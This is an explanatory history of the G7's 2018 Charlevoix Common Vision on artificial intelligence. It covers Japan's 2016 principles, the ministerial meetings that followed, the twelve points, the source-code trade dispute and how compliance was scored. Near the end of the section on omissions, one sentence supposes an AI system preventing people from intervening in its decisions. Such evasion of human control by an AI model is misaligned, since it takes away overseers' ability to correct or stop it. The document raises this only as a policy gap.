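# The G7 Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence (2018)

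## How the G7 came to issue a statement on AI, 2016 to 2018

The G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), or the Vision, is a statement that the leaders of seven large industrial democracies issued on 9 June 2018 at their summit in La Malbaie, Quebec. It has two introductory paragraphs and twelve numbered points, on subjects including privacy, research funding, retraining, gender equality and trade. It contains the G7 leaders' first commitments on artificial intelligence. The Vision is separate from the summit's communiqué, the main joint text. According to the Canadian government's catalogue entry for the G7's statement (2018), it was one of eight declarations that the leaders issued that day.

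The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Six of them held the first summit in 1975, after an oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The French foreign ministry, in *France's action in the G7* (2026), describes the G7 as an informal forum with no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates among the members each year, and the country that holds it hosts the summit, organizes the ministers' meetings and supplies the resources for the work. Japan held the presidency in 2016, Italy in 2017 and Canada in 2018.

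Much of the G7's policy work happens before the leaders meet. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the presidency sets the agenda and that ministers and the leaders' envoys, called sherpas, work out initiatives at earlier meetings. *France's G7 Presidency in 2026*, from the French Treasury, likewise describes ministerial tracks whose technical work informs the summit. Leaders also name subjects and leave ministers to work out the details. Because the G7 has no secretariat, a subject depends on the next presidency to take it up, as three successive presidencies did with AI.

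### Takamatsu, April 2016

AI entered the G7's agenda when the members' ministers for information and communication technology (ICT) met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016, for the first time in 21 years. Two weeks before the meeting, and soon after Google's program AlphaGo had beaten a Go grandmaster, The Japan Times (2016) reported that Japan would propose eight principles for AI research, amid concern that AI could eventually threaten humans. The government also planned to present an estimate that AI would bring Japan about ¥121 trillion by 2045. *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (The Nation, Thailand, 2016) reported that Japan would seek international rules that developers would have to obey.

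Sanae Takaichi, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, circulated a milder paper at the meeting. Her ministry's one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* asks members to begin discussing an international guideline. It refers to existing privacy and security guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of mostly wealthy countries. It covers "AI to be networked", meaning systems that work over networks and can therefore serve people across borders.

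An expert group at the ministry had revised the eight principles by July 2017. The table compares the two versions. The later version follows the summary in *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a set of slides from a ministry official.

| Principle | Paper circulated in April 2016 | Draft guidelines of July 2017: developers should |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behavior | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain the system's judgments |
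| User assistance | Take care that the system helps users and gives them chances to choose | Take into consideration that systems support users and can give them chances to choose |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to controllability |
| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | Pay attention to security |
| Safety | Take care that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties | Take into consideration that systems do not harm life, body or property through actuators or other devices |
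| Privacy | Take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties | Take the same point into consideration |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development | Respect the same two values |
| Accountability | Be accountable to users and other stakeholders | Make efforts to be accountable to them |
| Collaboration | (absent) | Pay attention to whether systems can connect and work together |

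Security means that a system should hold up under strain or attack, while safety means that it should not injure people. Transparency lets someone check what a system did, and controllability lets someone step in. According to The Nation's preview, which had the plainest account of controllability, people must be able to stop an out-of-control program in an emergency and correct its faulty reasoning. The page that Takaichi circulated has no such detail.

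The ministers adopted none of the eight, but they did adopt three documents. One, the G7's *Charter for the Digitally Connected World* (2016), does not mention AI. The G7's Joint Declaration (2016) mentions AI in only one of its 34 paragraphs, paragraph 27, which lists it with the Internet of Things, big data analytics, 5G and robotics. There the ministers reaffirmed that they would encourage research on all of these. They also planned to consider the wider social and economic effects while remaining "technology neutral", meaning their policy would not favor or single out one technology.

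The third document, the G7's annex to the declaration (2016), comes a little closer to what Japan wanted. It lists projects for which individual members invited partners. In one entry, Japan, Germany and Italy "welcome collaboration" on a study of networked AI, including an exchange of views on "possible principles" for developing it, but no member endorsed any principles. The ministry's list of the meeting's papers, *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, lists the eight principles as "Distributed material".

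Japanese accounts differ slightly on what the other members accepted. The ministry published *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016) on the day the meeting closed. *Outcomes* uses "we agreed" for promoting the Internet of Things and opposing data localization, the legal requirement to store or process data inside a country, but "Japan proposed" for AI. After the first day, The Japan Times reported Takaichi as saying that her colleagues had generally supported her call for further discussion. Two years later, Tsuchiya wrote that the participating countries had agreed to the minister's proposal, which she described as a proposal for G7 countries to lead international discussions aimed at a non-binding framework.

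The others most likely agreed to keep talking. The transcript of the closing press conference, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), supports this reading. Takaichi spoke about AI at some length and wanted the G7 to develop principles together with the OECD and other organizations. None of the seven other heads of delegation mentioned AI in their opening remarks. The British minister, Ed Vaizey, discussed it only when a reporter asked him about the eight principles. He called Japan's approach "very sensible" and said that Britain would like to help refine them. Takaichi also hoped that the leaders would consider the meeting's results at their summit in Ise-Shima the following month, but they made no commitments on AI for two more years.

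Japan continued to develop the principles at home. In 2016 the ministry set up the Conference toward AI Network Society, an advisory group of experts, and on 28 July 2017 it announced the group's draft guidelines in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The guidelines were titled "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions", and the OECD's *AI R&D Guidelines* likewise describes them as a basis for talks at the G7 and the OECD. The experts added the ninth principle, collaboration. They also set out five "basic philosophies", including a human-centered society, no excessive burden on developers, and guidelines that countries would share as non-binding "soft law".

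The wording in the table softened between 2016 and 2017, from ensuring human control to paying attention to it. An English summary on a slide is weak evidence, but the change is consistent with guidance that was never meant to be binding. Ichikawa (2025), in a chronology of Japanese AI policy, places the two drafts at the start of the country's work on AI principles.

### Turin, September 2017

Under Italy's presidency, the G7 returned to AI as part of industrial policy. At Taormina in May 2017, the leaders adopted the G7 People-Centered Action Plan on Innovation, Skills and Labor, which left the specific policies to their ministers. The ICT and industry ministers met in Turin on 26 September to work on the policies in their area. Their main subject was the "Next Production Revolution", a term for the combined effect of digital technologies, new materials and new processes on production.

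The G7 first used the phrase "human-centric AI" in its Turin declaration (2017). In the one paragraph devoted to AI, the ministers wrote that they shared "the vision of human-centric A.I." and tied it to innovation and growth in the digital economy. The phrase is in neither the charter nor the declaration from Takamatsu. It is less certain where the ministers found the phrase. Japan's experts had written of a human-centered society two months earlier, and the G7 leaders had called their own plan "people-centered" in May. The Turin ministers mentioned the Japanese guidelines by name as an example of the exchanges that had followed Takamatsu, but they gave no source for "human-centric."

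Nor did they define it. They came nearest in Annex 2, the G7's *Multistakeholder Exchange on Human Centric AI for Our Societies* (2017), where they wrote of advancing AI with a human-centric approach "in harmony with our laws, our policies and our values". The laws and policies of seven countries differ, and the ministers named none of them, so the phrase ruled out very little. "Multistakeholder" in the title means that companies, researchers and civil society take part as well as governments. The ministers then acknowledged the importance of four matters:

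- research into the economic, ethical, cultural, regulatory and legal issues that AI raises, so that policymakers, industry and civil society understand them;
- the discussions already under way about growth, jobs, productivity, innovation, accountability, transparency, privacy, cybersecurity and safety;
- multistakeholder approaches to the policy and regulatory questions, both technical and social;
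- how all of society can share fairly in the benefits of AI, and how present and future workers will get the skills to use it.

On AI, the ministers wrote of "understanding", "noting", "exploring" and "having a better understanding". None undertook to pass a law, spend money or hold a developer to a standard. They could write firmly when they agreed. In the main declaration they opposed unjustifiable data localization and rules that make companies hand over the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling it. They accepted, however, that governments may check such software for security. Ministers had taken both positions in Takamatsu, in nearly the same words. The annex titles differ in a similar way. The title of the annex on small firms contains "common policy approaches", the one on cybersecurity "actions", and the one on AI "exchange".

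Much of Japan's list now appeared only as topics for discussion or research. The ministers noted discussions of transparency, accountability, privacy, security and safety, and included ethics among the issues for research. Controllability and user assistance were no longer included.

The ministers expected the conversation to continue, with support from the OECD. Within weeks, the OECD held a conference on AI with the Japanese ministry in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017, according to Tsuchiya's slides.

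### Montreal, March 2018

Canada included AI in a meeting about work, which brought employment and innovation ministers to Montreal on 27 and 28 March 2018 under the theme "Preparing for jobs of the future". *Preparing for Jobs of the Future* (2018), a Government of Canada paper for public engagement, had introduced AI as one of several technologies that were changing employment, along with robotics, 3D printing and synthetic biology. Canadian officials wanted to respond through training and lifelong learning, with a strong focus on women and other groups underrepresented in the labor market.

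ITI, speaking for the American technology industry, welcomed that theme in *2018 G7 "Preparing for Jobs of the Future" Ministerial Meeting Recommended Outcomes* (2018) and supported efforts to encourage AI development. It also cautioned G7 members against getting ahead of their own domestic policymaking.

The G7's *Chairs' Summary* (2018) calls gender equality "a key underlying theme" of the meeting. The ministers called for more women in science and engineering and in leadership jobs, and for gender analysis in government budgets. Canada linked AI, jobs and gender in one announcement, promising $3 million over three years for up to 500 student work placements in AI. Employers could claim up to 70 percent of wages, to a maximum of $7,000, for placements they created for women and other underrepresented groups.

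The innovation ministers attached a separate statement on AI to the summary. In it they cited Takamatsu, the Japanese guidelines and Turin, and said they sought to build on "the common vision of human-centric AI". They organized their own contribution around growth, trust and inclusion.

The ministers expected AI to generate trillions of dollars a year as early as 2030, a forecast they took from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. They credited "market-led" innovation. They also took the Turin language on data localization and source code, which had covered trade in software generally, and applied it to AI almost unchanged.

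The ministers paired trust with adoption and called the two "necessary ingredients for economic growth". They listed ways to encourage both, including public education about the benefits of AI, respect for privacy, mechanisms for accountability, efforts to prevent misuse, and industry-led processes to promote safety in design. They also mentioned guidance, notably from industry, on human intervention in AI decisions, which is the closest the statement comes to Japan's principle of controllability. The Takamatsu paper had presented human control as a property that a system should have, but the ministers in Montreal presented it as one of many ways to make people comfortable with using AI.

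Inclusion meant bringing women, ethnic and religious minorities, LGBTQ people, people with disabilities, indigenous people, the old and the young into discussions with industry, government and universities. The ministers argued that everyone should be able to benefit from AI, and that the public would otherwise be less willing to support its adoption. They also expected these discussions to produce more representative and more useful systems.

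The Montreal statement went further than Turin by listing things that members "will endeavor to" do. They would invest in basic and early-stage applied research, help workers prepare for automation, encourage research on ethics and on bias in datasets, protect privacy, open government data for use in AI, and support voluntary technical standards. The word "endeavor" gave governments a lot of discretion, and the ministers set no funding amounts or dates. Their firm decisions were about further discussion. They would promote multistakeholder dialogue, with the OECD as convener, and hold a conference in Canada in the fall of 2018. A temporary working group would prepare the conference, which eventually met in December. Canada's social development minister, Jean-Yves Duclos, described the result modestly. The news report *G7 nations agree on a 'common vision' for AI* (2018) says he told reporters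 that the ministers had agreed on "some common approaches" and a list of best practices.

The leaders met ten weeks later. The G7 has no secretariat, so officials drafting for a summit have good reason to start from wording that all seven governments have already cleared. The newest such wording on AI came from a meeting on employment and innovation, and it clearly influenced the Vision. Six of the twelve points mention women or gender, and two cover skills and retraining. All that remains of controllability is the phrase about guidance on human intervention. A text developed through ministers for security or research might well have had different priorities.

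Canada set the agenda for both the ministers and the leaders, so its interest in jobs and gender equality would probably have reached the Vision even without the ministers' meeting in Montreal. The meeting added agreed language, which governments soon used. Two days before the leaders issued the Vision, Canada and France reaffirmed the Montreal statement in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The leaders then cited Montreal and Turin in the Vision's second paragraph but left out Takamatsu.

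## What the twelve points say

The Vision is about two pages long, and much of its wording comes from the statement on AI that the innovation ministers adopted in Montreal. The leaders shortened the ministers' text, divided it into twelve points and added more about women. They also changed the substance on privacy law and trade.

In the first of the opening paragraphs, the G7 leaders list problems that AI could help with, from feeding a growing population to countering harmful bias. They mention human rights only here, as something AI could help safeguard. Apart from privacy and bias, the twelve points barely touch on ways AI could violate people's rights. The paragraph ends with a sentence adapted from the Montreal statement, which calls for investment in entrepreneurship, education and the labor market. The leaders added research to the list, along with a reference to AI's effects on society.

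In the second paragraph, the G7 leaders argue that AI will foster growth, trust, gender equality and inclusion only in "a predictable and stable policy environment that promotes innovation". They credit this idea to the Montreal statement, but the ministers had used "predictability" more narrowly there, in a passage on data localization and source code. They wanted companies to have predictable "commercial relations".

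### Human-centric AI, privacy and security (points 1, 10 and 11)

The leaders copied point 1 almost word for word from a bullet in the G7 ministers' Montreal statement. They made three changes that affect its meaning:

| Part of the text | Ministers in Montreal, March 2018 | Leaders in Charlevoix, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance suitable approaches "as a means to promote human-centric AI and commercial adoption of AI" | "Endeavour to promote" both, "and continue to advance" suitable approaches |
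| Privacy | "safeguarding privacy" | "safeguarding privacy including through the development of appropriate legal regimes" |
| Enforcement | "the enforcement of applicable privacy legislation" | "the appropriate enforcement of applicable privacy legislation" |

The privacy change is the most important. The ministers had asked governments to enforce their existing privacy laws, while the leaders accepted that governments might need to develop new ones. This is the only place in the Vision where the leaders commit to developing law. The commitment is still loose, because a government satisfied with its existing rules could call them "appropriate" and change nothing.

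The word "appropriate" also weakens the clause on enforcement. A promise to enforce the law became a promise to enforce it appropriately, which implies that a regulator could go too far. It is unclear who wanted either change. The members' privacy laws differed widely at the time. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had taken effect two weeks earlier, while the United States had no general federal privacy law, so "appropriate" was probably wording that both could accept.

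The rest of point 1 is the ministers' text. Governments would invest in cybersecurity, publicize enforcement decisions and tell people how the law treats AI systems' use of their personal data. They would promote industry research on safety, data quality, data security and "assurance", meaning evidence that a system works as it should. They would also explore "other transformative technologies" for protecting privacy and transparency. The leaders named none, though the ministers in Montreal had discussed blockchain. The approaches were to be "technologically neutral", although the statement is about a single technology.

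The leaders did not define "human-centric AI", and they left out the G7 ministers' phrase from Turin about harmony with laws, policies and values.

Point 11 uses the firmest verb in the Vision: the leaders would "ensure" that the design and implementation of AI respect and promote "applicable frameworks" for privacy and data protection. Since "applicable" means whatever rules already apply in a country, the point adds no new protection. In point 10, the leaders would encourage initiatives, including industry-led ones, on digital security in AI, the Internet of Things and cloud services, as well as voluntary codes of conduct, standards or guidelines.

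### Investment and business adoption (points 2, 7 and 9)

Point 2 contains the Vision's fullest list of risks. The leaders would promote research that generates public trust, and would encourage companies to invest in AI that supports growth and women's economic empowerment. Companies should do this "while addressing" accountability, assurance, liability, security, safety, bias and potential misuse. Liability, meaning who pays when a system causes harm, does not appear in the Montreal statement on AI. The leaders did not explain what a company would have to do to address these risks, or who would check that it had done so.

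In point 7 they promise to promote the use of AI by companies, especially small and medium-sized ones and those outside the technology sector. The promise has no conditions about safety or trust. In Turin, the G7 ministers had explained the concern with small firms, which accounted for more than half of the members' GDP and 56 percent of employment but generally trailed larger companies in adopting digital technology.

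Under point 9, the leaders would encourage investment in AI to create opportunities for everyone, and especially to give "greater support and options for unpaid caregivers", most of whom are women. The Montreal statement on AI has nothing similar. The leaders did not describe how AI would help these caregivers.

### Skills and work (points 3 and 8)

Under point 3, the leaders would support lifelong education and retraining and share information on developing AI skills, including through apprenticeships and computer science courses. Point 8 calls for "active labour market policies", which are programs that help people into work, such as training or wage subsidies. In both points, the leaders single out women and people at risk of exclusion.

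Members were already running such programs and had compared them in another annex to the G7 chairs' summary from Montreal. Britain had announced a National Retraining Scheme, which included tests of AI in online courses on digital skills. France wanted its network of short, free digital courses to train 10,000 people by the end of 2018, and Italy gave companies a tax credit for training employees. A government could therefore satisfy much of points 3 and 8 by continuing its existing programs.

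The employment ministers had also discussed how to adapt social protection for people in non-standard jobs. The leaders left that out, so the Vision offers displaced workers new skills and help finding work, but no income support.

### Inclusion, dialogue and trust (points 4, 5 and 6)

In point 4, the leaders promise to "support and involve" women, underrepresented populations and marginalized people at every stage of developing and implementing AI. The ministers had wanted to bring these groups into discussions with industry and government, but the leaders gave them a larger role, as "creators, stakeholders, leaders and decision-makers". The leaders also dropped the ministers' list of specific groups, such as indigenous people and people with disabilities.

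Point 5 commits the leaders to facilitate multistakeholder dialogue on "how to advance AI innovation to increase trust and adoption". The wording presupposes that more adoption is the goal, though people who doubted that a particular use of AI was wise could still take part.

Point 6 begins with trust, "with particular attention to countering harmful stereotypes and fostering gender equality". The leaders would then encourage initiatives on safety and transparency, and they call for guidance on human intervention in decisions that AI systems make. For example, a bank employee could review and reverse an automated refusal of a loan. The ministers had expected this guidance to come "notably" from industry, but the leaders deleted that phrase. Their sentence can mean either that governments will provide the guidance or that the initiatives will.

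### Trade and the dispute over source code (point 12)

In the last point, the leaders support "an open and fair market environment" for AI, with a free flow of information that respects privacy rules. They would pursue this by addressing discriminatory trade practices such as forced technology transfer, unjustified data localization and source code disclosure.

The last two go back to paragraphs 17 and 26 of the G7 ministers' Takamatsu declaration. The leaders removed most of the qualifications that ministers had kept through Turin and Montreal:

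| Subject | Takamatsu, 2016 | Montreal, 2018 | The Vision, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data localization | Opposed where unjustifiable, considering "legitimate public policy objectives" | Same | "Unjustified" requirements; public policy objectives not mentioned |
| Source code rules | Opposed where they apply generally and make access or transfer a condition of market access | Same | "Source code disclosure", with neither condition |
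| Software concerned | Mass-market software | Same | No limit |
| Governments' interest in security checks | Recognized as legitimate | Same | Not mentioned |
| Forced technology transfer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Listed as a discriminatory practice |

Mass-market software is software that a company sells in the same form to many customers. Under the earlier wording, a government could demand the code of a system built for one hospital or bank, or examine mass-market products for security flaws, without contradicting the G7's position. Point 12 includes neither allowance. The leaders objected only to "discriminatory" practices, so the point could plausibly permit an inspection law that treats domestic and foreign companies alike, but they also list source code disclosure itself as an example of discrimination.

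The new item, forced technology transfer, probably came from trade negotiations. *IP, AI, Health Commitments Mere Footnotes In Quarrel Between G6 And Trump?* (Ermert, 2018) reported that the United States had recently raised the issue at the World Trade Organization. American diplomats used the term for Chinese rules that require foreign firms to share technology in return for access to the Chinese market. The summit's communiqué also mentions it, beside "cyber-enabled theft" (quoted in G7 Research Group, *2018 Charlevoix G7 Final Compliance Report*, 2019). Ermert saw its inclusion there as an attempt to ease tensions with Washington.

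It is less clear why the leaders dropped the older limits. They may have just wanted a shorter sentence, since they cited the Montreal statement with approval and disowned none of it. But at least one member already favored a broader rule. In a Montreal annex on innovation policy, Japan described its work with like-minded countries to "prohibit compulsory access to, or transfer of, source code" and listed no exceptions.

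Source code is the instructions that programmers write for a computer. Companies want to keep it secret because a competitor who obtains it can learn how a product works and copy the product. The Datasphere Initiative's *Negotiating competing interests in the Datasphere* says that trade agreements protect source code mainly to prevent forced technology transfer. It notes that the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade agreement that China championed, has no such protection, so its members can still demand code.

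In *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) doubt that these clauses help much. The governments that force companies to disclose code have not signed the treaties that forbid it. Companies also usually cannot invoke a trade treaty themselves, though they can sue under trade secret law.

They argue that inspectors need access because someone who can only feed a system inputs and observe the outputs may miss faults that the code or the training records would reveal. A weak audit can even do harm by creating unearned trust. And if regulators cannot look inside a system before it goes on sale, they may discover a violation only after it has harmed someone. Irion (2022) likewise argues in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that accountability will suffer if trade law restricts access to code.

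An inspector of a modern AI system would need more than its source code. Much of the system's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learns during training, which the code alone does not reveal. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, calls source code a starting point for audits but insufficient by itself. Jones and colleagues add that experts have no settled definition of "source code". A broad reading could cover algorithms, training data and even the interfaces through which outsiders test a system. The leaders did not define the term, so its meaning in point 12 is also unclear.

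Binding agreements have since made the dispute more concrete. The trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, drafted in 2018, contains a source code article without a mass-market limit. The article, quoted by the American intellectual property group KEI in comments on a US inquiry into AI accountability, forbids governments to demand source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of sale. It makes an exception for specific investigations and court proceedings. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, argued in Policy Options in 2026 that this exception comes too late, because regulators need to audit systems regularly, before anyone complains. He compared the rule to one that would stop Canada's health department from inspecting how companies make drugs.

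According to Jones and colleagues, the US government withdrew its support for source code clauses in October 2023 because it wanted room to regulate AI. The second Trump administration brought the clauses back. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association of large technology companies, quotes such clauses from ten new agreements. All ten allow a regulator to obtain code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against leaks.

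The EU gives its own authorities conditional access to source code. Under *Article 74* of its AI Act, they can obtain the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to check compliance and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 92* page describes a power to request access to models, including their source code, for evaluations. Draft procedures for using that power also listed model weights, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Jones and colleagues report that the EU scaled back its plans for the Act to stay consistent with its trade commitments.

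Most of these rules combine secrecy with some inspection, so the disagreement is about whether inspectors may look routinely or only in particular cases. The Takamatsu ministers had at least acknowledged that governments have reasons to look, but they mentioned only security, so their wording would not have clearly protected a bias audit of a mass-market product.

### The French version

Canada published the Vision in English and French. The G7's *Vision commune de Charlevoix sur l'avenir de l'intelligence artificielle* differs in meaning from the English in several places:

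| Point | English | French, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Address "gender and other biases" and "potential misuse" | Take into account gender equality and possible malicious uses |
| 6 | Guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making | Initiatives that guide human intervention at all stages of AI decision-making |
| 10 | Improve security in AI and in developing technologies such as cloud services | Improve security related to AI, and create technologies such as cloud services |
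| 11 | AI should "respect and promote" applicable privacy frameworks | AI applications should comply with established privacy frameworks |
| 12 | Address forced technology transfer, unjustified data localization and source code disclosure | Address forced technology transfer and source code disclosure |

Some of these differences look like slips. In point 10, the translator seems to have read "developing technologies" as the act of developing them, but the English refers to technologies that need better security. The French version of point 2 is narrower than the English because it mentions only gender biases and limits misuse to malicious acts. The French version of point 6 is broader, and it states that the initiatives provide the guidance, which the English leaves unclear.

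The largest difference is in point 12, where the French version omits the objection to data localization. This was probably an oversight too, because G7 ministers had opposed unjustifiable localization at three meetings in a row. The French version also puts no qualifier on the disclosure of source code, whereas in the English, "unjustified" could apply to both data localization and source code disclosure, which would leave room for justified inspections.

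### What the leaders left out

The Vision omits several of the Montreal ministers' plans. The ministers had wanted to share ways of opening government data to AI developers and to improve the quality of datasets. They had also supported efforts to inform the public about the benefits and wider implications of AI. The closest commitment in the Vision is the leaders' promise in point 1 to inform people about existing law. The Vision also omits the OECD's role as convener. Point 5 names no organization, and the leaders did not mention the conference planned for that fall.

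The leaders also dropped some language that favored industry. The ministers had called for removing "unjustifiable administrative and regulatory barriers for applied AI" and had credited "market-led" innovation. The Vision includes neither phrase, so it is slightly less hostile to regulation than the ministers' text the leaders started from.

The Common Vision does not define AI or set deadlines. It also sets no spending targets, although money was available. In Montreal, France had described a €10 billion innovation fund with AI among its priorities, and Canada a $950 million program for business-led research clusters. The leaders left spending decisions to each government and created no body to continue the work.

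The Vision does not mention military AI. It uses "security" to mean the protection of data and digital systems, and the phrase "potential misuse" is too general to show whether the leaders had weapons in mind.

The Common Vision also does not address the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. Japan had raised a version of this problem in 2016 with its principle of controllability. The leaders gave no sign that they meant to include loss of control when they mentioned safety in points 1, 2 and 6, though a generous reading of the word could cover it. Guidance on human intervention is of little use if a system can prevent people from intervening.

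## What force the statement had and how compliance was measured

The Vision is a political commitment. Unlike a treaty, which governments normally sign and then ratify, it creates no obligations under international law. The G7 leaders introduced its twelve points with the words "We, the Leaders of the G7, commit to". They included no procedure for ratifying the text, settling disputes or penalizing a member that ignored it, and they did not promise to review progress at a later summit.

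A government that broke such a promise therefore risked little more than embarrassment. The *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), from the University of Toronto's Global Governance Program, describes G7 summits as "informal, political, soft law" institutions. It argues that leaders would not spend so much time negotiating promises, or stake their reputations on them, if they had no intention of keeping them. That argument is more convincing for promises that leaders argue over in person than for wording they took from their ministers, like much of the Vision's.

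### What the verbs demand

With no enforcement, a lot depends on the verb in each point. The manual defines most of these verbs for the analysts who judge whether governments kept their word:

| Verb | Points | Definition in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Endeavour | 1 | None |
| Encourage | 2, 9, 10 | A soft commitment that requires no concrete action |
| Support | 3, 4, 6, 12 | Provide aid or backing |
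| Facilitate | 5 | Make easier, or help bring about |
| Foster | 6 | Encourage the development of something |
| Promote | 2, 7, 8, and 1 after "endeavour to" | Support or renew old efforts, or create new ones |
| Ensure | 11 | Make certain that something happens |

Point 1 commits governments only to "endeavour", so a government could keep it by making an effort that failed. A minister who gave a speech urging companies to invest in AI for caregivers could plausibly claim to have kept point 9. "Promote" requires some activity, but renewing an old program is enough. Only "ensure" requires a definite result, and the leaders used it only for existing privacy rules. The easiest promises to check are probably the modest ones to exchange information on AI skills (point 3) and to provide guidance on human intervention (point 6), because an outsider could look for the exchange or the guidance.

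The manual also classifies verbs as high or low binding, but inconsistently. One passage rates "promote" as high and "support" as low. Another rates both as high when they follow "committed to". Read literally, that rule would make almost every point in the Vision highly binding.

Firmer verbs seem to go with modestly better compliance. For the Lyon summit of 1996, the Global Governance Program gives an average of 78 percent for twelve promises with strong verbs and 60 percent for nine with weak ones. For 2025 it gives 78 percent and 35 percent, but the researchers had halved the score for the weak promises as a penalty. Without the penalty, that score would be about 70 percent. Leaders may also save firm verbs for things they already intend to do, in which case the verb predicts compliance without causing it.

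### Trump's withdrawal from the communiqué

President Trump left the summit early on 9 June to fly to Singapore. Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, then told reporters that all seven countries had found "consensus language". He also said that Canada would retaliate against American tariffs and would "not be pushed around" (CBS News, *Trump retracts his endorsement of G7 final statement*, 2018). Within hours, Trump wrote on Twitter, "I have instructed our U.S. Reps not to endorse the Communique" (The American Presidency Project, 2018). He blamed Trudeau's "false statements" and Canada's own tariffs.

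The withdrawal most likely did not affect the Vision. Trump named only the communiqué, and the Vision was one of the eight separate statements. None of his tweets that day mentions AI. The leaders also had ways to record that a member disagreed. The United States and Japan stayed out of the Ocean Plastics Charter, another of the summit's documents (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019, *2018 G7 Charlevoix Summit Interim Compliance Report*). In the communiqué, the promise to implement the Paris climate agreement lists every member except the United States. The leaders issued the Vision in all their names, with no exceptions.

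Trump may have used "the Communique" loosely to mean everything the summit produced. Even then, the practical effect would have been small, because the Vision placed no legal obligations on the United States.

It is also unclear how much the American agreement meant in the first place. Callaghan, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubted that Trump had paid attention to the communiqué's wording. He assumed that officials had negotiated it and submitted it to the leaders at the very end. He also argued that when summit hosts feign agreement, they damage the credibility of the leaders' other commitments. His example was tariffs, which the Vision does not mention, but officials may well have handled the AI text the same way.

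John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, has since described the American position in much stronger terms. In *G7 AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that the leaders made their 2018 AI commitments "with Donald Trump fully on board". In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), he added that Trump was there "to agree with every one" of the 2018 and 2025 commitments. Kirton was arguing for the G7's importance in both papers and offered no separate evidence of what Trump thought about AI in 2018. The documents support only the narrower conclusion that the United States joined the Vision and Trump's tweet did not undo that.

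### How the G7 Research Group counts promises

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals, has published yearly compliance reports since 1996. Volunteers write them. Under the group's current manual, a statement counts as a commitment if it is separate from the others, specific enough to measure, politically binding, about future action and binding on the members themselves. The group found 315 commitments in the Charlevoix documents, of which numbers 140 to 162 are in the Vision.

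The twelve points were counted as 23 commitments. Point 1 became five, points 4 and 6 became three each, and points 2, 3 and 8 became two each. The other six points count as one each.

Analysts usually split a sentence at "and" when the parts differ in substance, but the results are uneven. They divided point 4 into separate promises to women, underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals. They counted point 12 once, though it covers data flows, three trade practices and intellectual property. In point 1, they counted five methods of promoting human-centric AI but not the aim itself. The total of 23 is therefore a poor measure of how much the leaders promised. The total is also slightly unsettled, since Kirton counts 24 commitments on AI at Charlevoix but lists only the 23 in the Vision. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*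 gives 23.

The group cannot check hundreds of promises a year, so it selects some as priorities. For 2018–19 it tracked 20 of the 315. Hou and colleagues list all 20. Seven concern climate change and the environment, and none comes from the Vision.

This gap is surprising because the Global Governance Program now tells analysts to choose at least one promise from each separate document that contains any, and roughly in proportion to each document's share. Under that rule, the Vision, with about 7 percent of the summit's promises, would have had one or two of the 20 places. The rules may have been different in 2018. The G7 Research Group later tracked a similar promise, on skills for jobs in quantum technology, in its *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (2026). That promise also came from a separate vision statement.

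### What the scores cover

For each promise it tracks, the group gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. The European Union counts as an eighth member. Analysts average the scores and often convert the result to a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

An average of 0 therefore becomes 50 percent, which is what a government gets for only partly keeping its promise. Under the current manual, analysts who find no evidence after a full search must give −1, so a government that publishes little can score worse than it deserves.

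Only one of the Vision's promises has a score in Kirton's 2025 table. Number 158, the promise in point 8 to promote workforce development and reskilling, scored 75 percent, or +0.50. If the group scored all eight members, that average could come from four complying fully and four partly, or from six complying fully and two failing.

Kirton does not give the date of this assessment, the period it covered or the members' individual scores. It must be separate from the original tracking, which did not include number 158. His entry for number 157, on active labor market policies, still contains a working note that he assigned it to an analyst on 2 January 2025, with a deadline two weeks later. The group was probably reviewing old promises on AI at the time, and the 75 percent may come from the same work. Without the underlying report, a reader cannot check which actions the analysts counted or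 how strictly they judged them.

Even a fully documented score would cover only one of the 23 commitments, and that one was easy to meet because members were already running training programs. A government could score well on reskilling while ignoring privacy law, safety research or human intervention in AI decisions.

Kirton also reports that members have complied with the G7's priority commitments on AI at an average of 92 percent, well above the 78 percent average for all subjects since the G7 began. His table shows how few assessments this average includes:

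| Summit | AI commitments counted | Assessed | Score | Subject of the assessed promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 1 | 75% | Workforce development and reskilling |
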